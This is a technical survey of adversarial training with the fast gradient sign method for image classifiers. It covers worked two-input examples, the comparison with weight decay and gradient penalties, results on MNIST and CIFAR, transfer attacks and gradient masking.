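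$$F(\theta, x, y) = J\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues had instead mixed the clean and the adversarial loss:

$$\tilde J(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1 - \alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big).$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in every experiment. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they did not look for a better value.

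In *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015), Shaham, Yamada and Negahban expected training time to double because each step takes two forward and two backward passes. Nøkland reported roughly 70% more time per epoch (one run through the training data). The increase is probably smaller because the first backward pass can skip the gradients for the weights. If a forward pass, the backward pass through the layers and computing the weight gradients each take about one unit of time, an ordinary step takes three units and Nøkland's takes five, or 67% more. Goodfellow and colleagues' mixture takes six because it needs weight gradients from both backward passes.

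The two-input classifier from earlier can illustrate one training step. Its weights are $(3, -1)$, its bias stays at zero, and the input $(1, 1)$ has the label "yes". Here the model converts its score $s$ into a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-s})$ for "yes". On the clean input, the score is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $(-0.36, 0.12)$, so with an epsilon of 0.5 the altered input is $(0.5, 1.5)$. Its score is 0 and its loss is 0.69. The gradient of the loss on the altered input with respect to the weights is $(-0.25, -0.75)$, so with a learning rate of 1 the new weights are $(3.25, -0.25)$.

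| | Weights | Score at (1, 1) | Epsilon FGS needs | Energy FGS needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the step | (3, −1) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After an ordinary step | (3.12, −0.88) | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| After an adversarial step | (3.25, −0.25) | 3 | 0.86 | 1.47 |

The ordinary step raises both weights equally, because both clean inputs are 1. The attack had raised the second input and lowered the first, so the adversarial step raises the second weight three times as much as the first. Part of the gain comes from taking a larger step. An ordinary step long enough to reach the same score of 3 would end at $(3.5, -0.5)$, where FGS needs a noise energy of 1.13.

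The update treats the noise as a constant. The sign function's derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for how the noise will change with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried differentiable perturbations, such as small rotations of the input or the addition of a scaled copy of the gradient. Training could then account for this change, but it regularised the network much less, perhaps because the resulting examples were easier to classify.

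Shaham and colleagues derived the same procedure from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that looks for solutions that hold up under the worst error in the data. The ideal objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x_i + \eta_i, y_i).$$

Solving the inner problem exactly is intractable for a deep network. The algorithm therefore takes one step uphill on a linear approximation of the loss in place of the inner problem, and one step downhill in place of the outer problem. When the perturbation's maximum norm is limited, the uphill step is FGS.

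### The exact loss for logistic regression

Logistic regression is the one-layer model used in the example above. FGS finds the worst noise for it exactly, so the adversarial loss has a closed form. Let the labels be $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and let $\zeta(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$ be the softplus function, which is close to zero for very negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large positive $z$. The clean loss is $\zeta(-y(w^\top x + b))$. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is a positive number times $-yw$, so FGS replaces $x$ with $x - \epsilon y \operatorname{sign}(w)$. Since $y^2 = 1$ and $w^\top \operatorname{sign}(w) = \|w\|_1$,

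$$-y\big(w^\top (x - \epsilon y \operatorname{sign}(w)) + b\big) = \epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b),$$

and the adversarial loss, averaged over the training data, is

$$\mathbb{E}\; \zeta\big(\epsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues printed a slightly different formula:

$$\mathbb{E}\; \zeta\big(y(\epsilon \|w\|_1 - w^\top x - b)\big).$$

Here $y$ also multiplies the noise term, which is wrong for one of the two labels. The derivation uses $-\operatorname{sign}(w)$ as the sign of the gradient, which is correct only when $y = 1$. When $y = -1$, the formula subtracts the noise term instead of adding it, so the noise lowers the loss. Take the weights $(3, -1)$ again and the input $(-1, -1)$, which has a score of $-2$ and the label "no". The clean loss is 0.127. At an epsilon of 0.1, the correct adversarial loss is 0.184, but the printed formula gives 0.087. *Adversarial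 Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) points out the missing label in the gradient and gives the corrected loss. The mistake doesn't affect the FGS formula itself or the objective for deep networks, because both use the full gradient.

The corrected loss has a direct connection to noise energy. FGS brings the score of a correctly classified input to zero at $\epsilon^* = y(w^\top x + b)/\|w\|_1$, so the loss is also

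$$\zeta\big(\|w\|_1 (\epsilon - \epsilon^*)\big).$$

Training lowers this loss by raising each example's threshold $\epsilon^*$ above the epsilon used in training, which also increases the noise energy that FGS needs to succeed.

The weights $(3, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ both give the input $(1, 1)$ a score of 2 and a clean loss of 0.127. At an epsilon of 0.5, the adversarial loss is 0.69 for $(3, -1)$ and 0.31 for $(1, 1)$, because the L1 norms of the weights are 4 and 2. To fool the model, FGS needs an epsilon of 0.5 and an energy of 0.5 with $(3, -1)$, but an epsilon of 1 and an energy of 2 with $(1, 1)$. The smallest possible energy of fooling noise also rises from 0.4 to 2. FGS noise matches this minimum for $(1, 1)$ because the two weights are equal.

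### Why this is not the same as weight decay

The L1 norm also appears in L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty to the clean loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\; \zeta\big(-y(w^\top x + b)\big) + \lambda \|w\|_1.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the position of the norm in the loss matters. Weight decay pulls $\|w\|_1$ down with the same force $\lambda$ however well the model does. In the adversarial loss, the norm is inside the softplus function, so the force is $\epsilon$ times the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer on the attacked input. This force is $0.5\epsilon$ when the model is undecided and $0.01\epsilon$ when it is 99% sure of the correct answer, so an example with a wide enough margin contributes almost no penalty.

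Weight decay also overestimates the damage an attacker can do. In a model with many labels, it penalizes weights as if the attacker could shift each label's score separately, though a single noise vector can rarely cause the worst shift in all of them. The maxout network on MNIST trained well on FGS examples with an epsilon of 0.25, but an L1 penalty on its first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept its training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients brought no benefit on unseen data.

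Galloway and colleagues doubted that the penalty fades in practice. It fades only when the model classifies attacked inputs correctly and confidently, which a linear model may be unable to do at a large epsilon. They trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s at an epsilon of 0.25, and the model was in the nearly straight part of the softplus function for most of its training. There the adversarial loss behaves like the clean loss plus an ordinary L1 weight decay term, $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. They also trained the same linear model with weight decay, a comparison that Goodfellow and colleagues had left out.

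| Training | Clean test error | Error under FGS, epsilon 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 weight decay, coefficient 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 weight decay, coefficient 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| FGS training, epsilon 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

At the same clean error, FGS training protected best against FGS, though weight decay protected much better than its reputation suggested. A far stronger L1 penalty reduced the FGS error to 25%. Galloway and colleagues did not take low FGS error as a sign of general robustness, since an attacker could reduce the FGS-trained model to chance accuracy by changing a few well-chosen pixels. They preferred L2 weight decay, which gave moderate protection against both attacks and was stable at any strength. FGS training at an epsilon of 0.5 failed completely on this task.

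They explain the difference between weight decay and adversarial training geometrically. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not move the decision boundary, so the size of the weights matters only through the loss. Large weights make the softplus curve steep, so only misclassified examples and those near the boundary influence it. Weight decay flattens the curve, so more distant examples also influence the boundary. Adversarial training keeps the steepness the same and shifts every example a fixed distance towards the wrong side.

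Whether the penalty fades therefore depends on the data. If some set of weights gives every training example a threshold above epsilon, the model can scale those weights up and drive the adversarial loss towards zero. If no such weights exist, some examples will always keep the penalty alive. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved where training leads in the first case for a model without a bias. With any constant step size, gradient descent turns the weights towards the direction $u$ of length 1 that maximises

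$$\min_i \big( y_i x_i^\top u - \epsilon \|u\|_1 \big),$$

the worst margin that remains after the attack. Earlier work had proved this only for step sizes that shrink exponentially with the number of inputs.

One of their datasets shows how far this can be from the result of ordinary training. It has two examples with the same label, $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$. Ordinary training on them converges to weights in the ratio 2 to 1. At an epsilon of 1/4, the attack can reduce the second value of the first example to zero, and adversarial training converges to the direction $(1, 0)$, which ignores the second input. Convergence is extremely slow, because the remaining distance to that direction shrinks like $\ln\ln t / \ln t$ after $t$ steps, an expression that still equals about 0.19 after a million steps.

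### Deep networks: a penalty on the input gradient

A deep network has no single weight vector, but the same reasoning works with the input gradient in its place. To first order, FGS raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of that gradient. Nøkland's objective is therefore approximately

$$J(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon \|\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\|_1.$$

In Goodfellow and colleagues' equal mixture, only half of the loss comes from attacked inputs, so the penalty has a coefficient of $\epsilon/2$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states this equivalence formally and extends it to other norms. If the attack limits the L2 norm of the noise, the penalty is on the L2 norm of the gradient. Drucker and LeCun proposed that form in 1991, under the name double backpropagation, to improve performance on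 new data.

Penalising the gradient directly requires differentiating through backpropagation. FGS training has the same effect, to first order, using two ordinary backpropagation passes. If we hold the signs in the noise fixed, the weight gradient at the altered input equals the weight gradient at the clean input plus the gradient of the penalty. Nøkland called the difference between these two weight gradients the adversarial gradient.

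For logistic regression, the approximation adds a penalty of $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ times the probability of the wrong answer on the clean input. The penalty therefore shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer, as the exact loss does. The approximation is accurate only for small noise because it leaves out the curvature of the loss. For the weights $(3, -1)$ and the input $(1, 1)$, it gives a loss of 0.175 at an epsilon of 0.1, where the exact value is 0.184. At an epsilon of 0.5, it gives 0.37 instead of 0.69.

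Experiments support the link, at least for small noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks with adversarial training and with the gradient penalty, and found that the two corresponded well. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) compares penalties on a VGG network, a standard convolutional design, using CIFAR-10 images. Networks with the L1 penalty tended to resist FGS better than those with L2, as the theory predicts for an attack that limits the maximum norm of the noise. But a gradient describes a network's behavior only very close to an input. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats an older objection that such penalties cannot solve the problem alone because they constrain a network only very near its training examples.

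Goodfellow and colleagues found that the weights of their adversarially trained network were more localised and easier to interpret. In Nøkland's experiments, adversarial training made the first-layer weights look more like pen strokes, and the share of hidden units that output exactly zero rose from 39% to 61%.

### Random noise as a control

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether random noise would work as well as noise computed from the gradient by training a maxout network on MNIST digits with random noise. In one run, they randomly added $\epsilon$ to each pixel or subtracted it, which gives the noise the same energy as FGS noise before any clipping. In another, they drew each pixel's change uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

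| Training | Error on FGS examples | Average confidence in wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random, plus or minus epsilon | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random, uniform | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGS noise | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training with random noise gave essentially no protection, because the noise makes many inputs easier to classify instead of harder. In the two-input example with weights $(3, -1)$, an FGS perturbation with an epsilon of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.184, while random signs raise it to 0.132 on average over the four combinations. Averaging over random signs cancels the first-order term and leaves a much smaller one that depends on curvature.

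The control, training with random noise, did lower the error on clean test data. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) reports clean test errors on MNIST of 1.11% for networks trained without noise, 0.843% with random noise and 0.788% with FGS noise. Random noise gave about five sixths of the improvement, though the L2 norms tried were much larger, at 5 to 15 compared with 1.4 to 2.8 for FGS. A lower test error therefore does not by itself show that resistance to FGS caused it, because random noise seems to add almost no such resistance and can still produce most of the gain.

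### Why it might help on unseen data

Nøkland speculated that the training helps by widening the margin between the examples and the decision boundary. FGS noise points roughly towards the nearest part of the boundary, so an update that puts the altered input on the correct side also pushes the boundary away from the clean input. The next time the example comes up, the nearest part of the boundary may lie in another direction, and training pushes there too, until the pressures from all the examples balance. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, maximise the margin explicitly. This explanation could also account for why random noise is less efficient. Training on it pushes the boundary away in every direction at once, and a network with limited capacity may then fail to widen the margin where it is narrowest.

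A wide margin around the training examples helps with new inputs only if the new inputs fall close to them. Shaham and colleagues expected an improvement on the explicit assumption that many test inputs lie close to training inputs of the same class.

Miyato and colleagues described much the same benefit in terms of smoothness, meaning that a good model's output probabilities should not change abruptly near a training input. L2 weight decay can only smooth the model everywhere, which lowers accuracy when the penalty is strong. Adversarial training instead smooths the model around each example, in the direction where it changes fastest. They also introduced a variant, virtual adversarial training, which uses the noise that changes the model's output probabilities most. It doesn't need labels, so it also works on unlabelled data.

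Miyato and colleagues tested the idea on two artificial problems with easily seen correct boundaries. The points of each class lay along a curve in a plane embedded in 100 dimensions, and the network had only 16 training points. With no regularisation or with L2 weight decay, the network learned clearly wrong boundaries. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, failed on one problem, and random noise failed on the other. Only adversarial training and its virtual variant produced boundaries that followed the curves on both problems, and their test errors were much lower than those of the other methods. This is good evidence that the direction of the noise matters when data are very scarce. On MNIST, which has a far larger training set, adversarial training had only a small advantage over random noise.

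Smoothness at the training points may also fail to carry over to new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a striking difference in the size of input gradients between training and test data. They suggested that away from the training examples, a network's gradients may move back towards what they were before training.

Goodfellow and colleagues considered the choice of examples more important. They argued that the network learns nothing from most noisy copies of an image within the limit, and that FGS picks out the ones the network is likely to get wrong. They compared this to active learning, in which a model asks a person to label the most informative inputs. Here a simple rule replaces the person by giving the altered image the same label as the original. That label is reliable only if epsilon is too small to change what the image shows.

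The model must also be able to fit the harder examples. A linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training point and still give different outputs at different points, but a network with enough hidden units can. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected adversarial training to help only when the model has spare capacity, and to hurt a model that already underfits. They saw underfitting when they applied the noise to the last hidden layer, which has only a linear layer above it.

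### What theory predicts for one-layer models

The explanations above are informal. For one-layer models, mathematicians can say more precisely what FGS training does to the weights.

Linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a label, is the clearest case. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, studied training on the worst noise under the squared-error loss. With noise limited to $\epsilon$ in the maximum norm, the loss on one example is

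$$\big(|y - x^\top w| + \epsilon\|w\|_1\big)^2 = (y - x^\top w)^2 + 2\epsilon\,|y - x^\top w|\,\|w\|_1 + \epsilon^2\|w\|_1^2.$$

The middle term is an L1 penalty whose strength is proportional to the size of the error. The Lasso is the standard method with a fixed L1 penalty, and statisticians use it because it sets many weights to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues compared adversarial training with the Lasso on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. The two methods gave almost indistinguishable weights as the strength of the regularisation varied.

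Adversarial training and the Lasso behave differently when the model has more weights than training examples and can fit the data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that below a certain epsilon, adversarial training still fits the training data exactly, and selects the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm. The Lasso only approaches this solution as its penalty shrinks to zero. With one input, one weight and the training example $x = 1$, $y = 1$, the square root of the adversarial loss is $|1 - w| + \epsilon|w|$. The minimum stays at $w = 1$ for every epsilon below 1, then jumps to $w = 0$ once epsilon exceeds 1, whereas the Lasso would shrink $w$ gradually. So a small epsilon affects how a model memorises noisy labels but does not stop it from memorising them.

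The theorem assumes worst-case noise, which FGS adds except when the error on an example is exactly zero. The gradient is then also zero, so FGS adds no noise. Any model that fits every example exactly therefore has an FGS loss of zero, whatever its L1 norm.

Ribeiro and colleagues also bounded the prediction error, assuming that the data come from a true linear model plus random noise. Adversarial training has the same kind of guarantee as the Lasso if epsilon is proportional to $M\sqrt{(\log n)/N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, $n$ the number of inputs and $M$ the largest input value. This epsilon does not depend on the amount of noise in the data, which is usually unknown, whereas the Lasso's penalty must be matched to it. The guarantee is for predictions at the training inputs, measured against the noise-free outputs, so it does not directly cover new inputs. With enough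 data, the required epsilon is also too large for the model to fit the training data exactly.

Zuo (2018), in *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion for a wider family of one-layer models that includes logistic regression. The results require that the training examples are independent and come from a model of the same form as the one being trained, and that epsilon shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the number of examples $N$ grows. For logistic regression, the inputs must also rarely take extreme values. Then the errors in the estimated weights shrink at the same rate as epsilon, and training can set the weights of irrelevant inputs to exactly zero with high probability. The strength of the penalty again adjusts to the average size of the prediction errors.

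Zuo also found that FGS training can add a bias to the weights that the Lasso does not. This happens unless the data are what Zuo called sign neutral, meaning that positive and negative errors balance out across the input space. Linear regression with symmetric noise easily meets this condition. In logistic regression, the sign of the error depends on the label, so an unbalanced sample can violate the condition. Zuo left open whether the bias helps or hurts performance on new data.

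These results predict that FGS training should help in roughly the same situations as the Lasso, when only a few of many inputs matter. Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment on predicting a trait of wheat plants from their genes is consistent with this. With 1,000 genetic features, well-tuned adversarial training and a well-tuned Lasso both did clearly better on test data than the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm. As the number of features grew, the three methods became about equally good. In some of their other experiments, the training epsilon that gave the lowest error under attack differed from the attacker's epsilon.

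## How much more noise does an adversarially trained model withstand?

FGS training cut the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The attack used an epsilon of 0.25, which gives the noise an energy of 49 before clipping. If each digit has a single energy threshold above which FGS succeeds, the median threshold rose from below 49 to above 49, but a test at one epsilon can't show by how much. The trained network still made its remaining mistakes with high confidence, so low confidence would be a poor way to detect them.

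### The same noise at two sizes

Nøkland used two epsilons, which is enough to estimate roughly how many times more noise an adversarially trained model withstands. One network, with two hidden layers of 400 units, was trained on FGS noise at an epsilon of 0.08, and another of the same design was trained in the ordinary way. Nøkland computed the test noise on a separate ordinary network, so both models were tested on identical images.

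| Epsilon | Noise energy before clipping | Error, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 49 | 22% | 4% |
| 0.50 | 196 | 47% | 18% |

The adversarially trained network made slightly fewer errors at a perturbation size of 0.50 than the ordinary network did at 0.25. Doubling the perturbation size quadruples the noise energy, so adversarial training let the network withstand about four times as much at a similar error rate.

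Clipping should barely alter this ratio on MNIST. If a pixel is exactly 0 or 1, clipping removes either the whole change or none of it at both epsilons. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image have one of these two values and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

The training noise had an energy of only 5, so the network still classified digits fairly well under noise far stronger than any it had trained on. But the test noise was a weak attack. At an epsilon of 0.25 it made the ordinary network misclassify 22% of the digits, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues' direct attack made theirs misclassify 89.4%. No network can be truly robust at an epsilon of 0.50, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey and an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square. The factor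 of four compares two models under one weak attack, and it doesn't give the smallest perturbation that would cause an error in either.

### What a transfer test adds

Nøkland's test is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the noise on one model and applies it to another. A direct attack, which uses the target's own gradient, can fail because the decision boundary is far away, or because the gradient points in an unhelpful direction even though the boundary is close. A transfer attack can expose the second case because it does not use the target's gradient.

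An attacker with full access to a model can also try noise from other models. The error under transferred noise is therefore a lower bound on the error under the best possible attack. If the transfer error is higher than the error under a direct attack, the direct attack overstates the model's robustness. A low transfer error is much weaker evidence about robustness, since the noise may suit the other model better.

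Goodfellow and colleagues tested each network on noise computed from the other's gradient. Noise from the original network fooled the adversarially trained one on 19.6% of digits, slightly more than the 17.9% when the noise came from the trained network's own gradient. Noise from the trained network fooled the original on 40.9%, less than half of the 89.4% when the noise came from the original's own gradient. The first comparison suggests that the trained network's gradient may have become a slightly worse guide to its weaknesses, but the gap is under two percentage points, and most of the gain in robustness remains.

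Tramèr and colleagues found much larger gaps on MNIST. They trained several networks on FGS noise with an epsilon of 0.3 (an energy of 71 before clipping) and attacked them at the same epsilon. For each network, the table gives the error under its own FGS noise and under the most harmful FGS noise from another model.

| Network | Direct, ordinary | Direct, trained | Transfer, ordinary | Transfer, trained |
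| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, two convolutional layers | 64.7% | 2.2% | 61.5% | 10.7% |
| B, three convolutional layers and input dropout | 85.0% | 11.6% | 85.9% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 75.7% | 4.3% | 72.8% | 17.9% |
| C, convolutional with tanh units | 81.8% | 3.7% | 59.4% | 29.3% |
| D, fully connected | 92.4% | 25.5% | 74.1% | 32.1% |

Before adversarial training, the direct attack was stronger than transfer on every network except B, where the two were almost equal. Afterwards, transfer was stronger on every network except B. The difference is most striking for network C, whose error under direct attack fell by a factor of 22 while its error under transfer only halved. Its robust accuracy at this epsilon is at most 70.7%, although its accuracy under the direct attack alone is 96.3%.

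Tramèr and colleagues attribute network B's different behaviour to input dropout, which randomly removes some pixels during training. They believe this made the training noise more varied.

### Accuracy against L2 noise

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, measured noise by its L2 norm, so their results convert directly to energy. They first attacked an ordinary LeNet with three kinds of one-step noise and plotted its accuracy as the norm rose from 0 to 4. At a given norm, FGS reduced accuracy the least. A step along the gradient itself reduced it much more, and a step towards the nearest decision boundary, estimated much as in DeepFool's first step, reduced it slightly more than that.

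Huang and colleagues then compared training methods using noise with an L2 norm of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. FGS noise with these norms would change each input value by about 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under the nearest-boundary step. The last column shows networks they trained only on noisy inputs, with the L2 norm of the noise fixed.

| Network | Noise energy | Ordinary | Dropout | FGS training | L2 training |
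| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | 2.25 | 7.4% | 19.3% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 2.25 | 50.1% | 48.9% | 90.4% | 96.3% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 41.0% | 46.6% | 73.4% | 75.0% |
| Same, with batch normalisation | 0.25 | 73.8% | 68.7% | 75.4% | 75.9% |

With a noise energy of 2.25, this attack left half of the digits correctly classified by the ordinary LeNet, so 2.25 was almost exactly the median energy it needed. After FGS training, the same energy caused errors on only one digit in ten. The result for the network with two hidden layers looks even better, but the comparison is less fair because the FGS-trained version had 500 units per layer and the ordinary one had 100.

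The gain from FGS training nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10 when the networks used batch normalisation, which rescales their internal values during training. Batch normalisation alone raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 41.0% to 73.8%, and FGS training added only 1.6 points. Huang and colleagues used only one-step attacks, which can't show whether batch normalisation moved the boundaries that far or just made a single gradient less useful to the attacker.

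They also tested every network on a fixed set of images with noise generated from an ordinary network. The FGS-trained LeNet classified 97.4% of these correctly, compared with 90.7% when the same kind of attack used its own gradient. The direct attack was stronger, as expected when the gradient is a good guide. Tramèr and colleagues found the direct attack weaker on most of their networks, perhaps because their noise had about thirty times as much energy.

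### The gain at several noise levels

*Parseval Networks* (2017) reports accuracy under FGS at four signal-to-noise ratios, so the gain can be estimated at several points. The networks were wide residual networks, a large convolutional design. For adversarial training, the experimenters replaced half of each mini-batch with single-step adversarial examples and chose the noise size at random. The last column below gives the noise energy divided by the energy at which the ordinary network would have the same accuracy, estimated by straight-line interpolation between the published points.

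| Signal-to-noise ratio | Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | Energy gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 dB | 90.16% | 91.17% | – |
| 45 dB | 85.97% | 88.90% | 2.2 |
| 40 dB | 76.62% | 86.75% | 3.9 |
| 33 dB | 67.21% | 84.87% | 14 |

The same calculation for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, gives a gain of about ten at 33 dB. So adversarial training does not multiply the noise energy a model can withstand by a fixed factor. On CIFAR-10 the factor grows because the adversarially trained network's accuracy hardly falls between 40 and 33 dB, although the noise energy increases fivefold.

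A curve this flat is open to two readings. The boundaries may be far away, or larger FGS steps may have stopped finding them.

*Parseval Networks* mainly proposes keeping the weight matrices nearly orthogonal, which limits how much each layer can amplify a change. Without any adversarial training, this method protected against the smallest noise better than adversarial training did, with an accuracy of 93.03% at 50 dB and 90.40% at 45 dB. At 33 dB, where the noise is larger, its accuracy was only 69.10%.

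### More varied training noise

In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016), Rozsa, Rudd and Boult asked whether a network gains more from several kinds of noise than from FGS alone. They fine-tuned each of three ordinary LeNets on adversarial digits they had generated from that network in advance.

Their main method, hot/cold, aims at a particular wrong label. It uses the network's scores just before the softmax to build a vector with a positive entry for the target label, a negative entry for the original label and zeros elsewhere. Propagating this vector back to the image gives a direction that raises the target label's score and lowers the original's. A search along that direction finds the smallest step that changes the predicted label. The method gives nine directions per digit, one for each wrong label, whereas FGS gives only one.

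| Fine-tuning data | Error on held-out adversarial digits |
| --- | --- |
| None | 64.21% |
| One million digits with small random deformations | 48.35% |
| FGS | 31.06% |
| Raw gradient instead of its sign | 29.61% |
| Hot/cold, nine target labels | 21.10% |
| Hot/cold, nine target labels, noise 5% longer | 14.85% |

The test set held 70,000 images made from all three original networks, so much of it tested whether images made to fool one network also fool another. This is why the ordinary networks' error is below 100%. Fine-tuning on FGS images halved the error, and fine-tuning on the most varied set halved it again. Lengthening the noise by 5% adds only about 10% to its energy but removed almost a third of the remaining errors.

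However, the comparison favours the hot/cold method, because twelve of the fourteen kinds of noise in the test set were versions of it and only one was FGS. The training set for the hot/cold method with nine labels was also larger, at about 340,000 images compared with 38,000 for the raw gradient.

These error rates don't measure how much more noise energy the trained model withstands. Most of the test images used noise just large enough to fool the network used to generate it, so a small shift of the decision boundary could correct many of them. Rozsa and colleagues rescaled their plots of noise size to a maximum of 1, so the plots don't give the absolute norms. They also fine-tuned GoogLeNet on about 250,000 hot/cold photographs, but reported only its error on clean images.

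### How the gain depends on the training epsilon

A model trained at a small epsilon can still be vulnerable to noise transferred from another model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attacker who trains a substitute model to imitate the target and computes FGS noise on the substitute. An MNIST model trained at an epsilon of 0.15 misclassified up to 71.25% of the resulting images, but the attack was no longer effective against a model trained at 0.3. In Tramèr and colleagues' results at 0.3, though, network C still misclassified 29.3% of digits with transferred noise.

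In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) covered a wider range of training epsilons than earlier measurements. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, with three random seeds per setting, and tested each network under direct FGS at its training epsilon. They measured the noise after clipping, which removed a little over 40% of its energy. The energy in the table is the square of their average L2 norm, and the gain comes from interpolating the ordinary network's accuracy between the measured norms.

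| Epsilon | Noise energy | Ordinary | FGS-trained | Energy gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 0.029 | 85.5% | 86.9% | 2.5 |
| 4/255 | 0.11 | 80.6% | 85.1% | 3.4 |
| 8/255 | 0.44 | 66.1% | 80.4% | 3.8 |
| 16/255 | 1.8 | 29.6% | 72.1% | 6.3 |
| 32/255 | 6.9 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 8.6 |

The gain rises steadily with epsilon. The first two values are uncertain because they depend on small differences in accuracy, and part of those differences was already there on clean digits. The training and test epsilons rise together, so the table can't separate the effect of stronger training from that of stronger test noise. The accuracies are for fixed noise levels, so they don't give the minimal perturbation for each digit.

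Ismalej and colleagues also attacked the same networks with a single step along the gradient itself, limiting the step's L2 norm. At the highest setting, this noise had an energy of 2.3, a third that of the FGS noise, yet it reduced the FGS-trained network's accuracy to 38.9%. An ordinary network falls to that accuracy at an energy of about 0.72, so the gain was only 3.1, compared with 8.6 under FGS. A network trained on the L2 steps instead had more even gains, about 5 against those steps and 7 against FGS. Much of the FGS-trained network's apparent advantage therefore came from being tested with the same attack it was trained on.

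## Can a model resist this attack and still be easy to fool?

A model can resist FGS and still be easy to fool. Training can change the gradient near the inputs so that FGS steps in a useless direction and fails, even though the decision boundary hasn't moved and a small amount of noise can still fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking. When FGS succeeds, the noise energy it used is only an upper bound on the minimum needed to fool the model, and when it fails, it gives no bound.

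A small change to the two-input classifier from earlier is enough to produce it. Add a ripple to the score:

$$s = 3x_1 - x_2 - 0.1 \sin\big(40(x_1 - 1)\big).$$

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.1, and the input $(1, 1)$ still has a score of 2. But the ripple changes the slope along $x_1$ at that input from 3 to −1, so FGS raises $x_1$ instead of lowering it. The score stays above 1.9 at every epsilon, so FGS never fools the model. The noise $(-0.6, 0.2)$, which has an energy of 0.4 as before, still fools it by bringing the score to −0.09.

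### Fine-tuning judged by a different attack

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested FGS training with a different attack, DeepFool. They took the four smaller networks from their comparison of DeepFool and FGS, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, and trained each for five more epochs at half the learning rate. They used only altered training images, made with either FGS or DeepFool, and kept the same altered images for all five epochs. As a control, they trained for five more epochs on the original images. After each epoch, they measured the relative noise norm with DeepFool.

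Training on DeepFool images raised this norm by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on Network in Network, which roughly doubles the noise energy. Training on FGS images could leave a network easier to fool than before. It also raised the clean test error of all four networks:

| Network | Original images | DeepFool images | FGS images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
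| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the FGS images contained too much noise. They multiplied the DeepFool noise by two and by three, which multiplies its energy by four and nine, and fine-tuned a network on the resulting images. The network became less robust as the noise increased. They also showed a handwritten 1 that starts to look like a 7 as the noise grows, so training on such an image with the label "1" teaches the network the wrong label.

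The magnification test shows that too much noise does harm, but it doesn't show that size was the only problem with the FGS images. Shrinking the FGS noise to the size of DeepFool's would have been a more direct test, but the paper doesn't report one. The DeepFool results also have a weakness, since the same attack was used to make the training images and to measure the gain in robustness.

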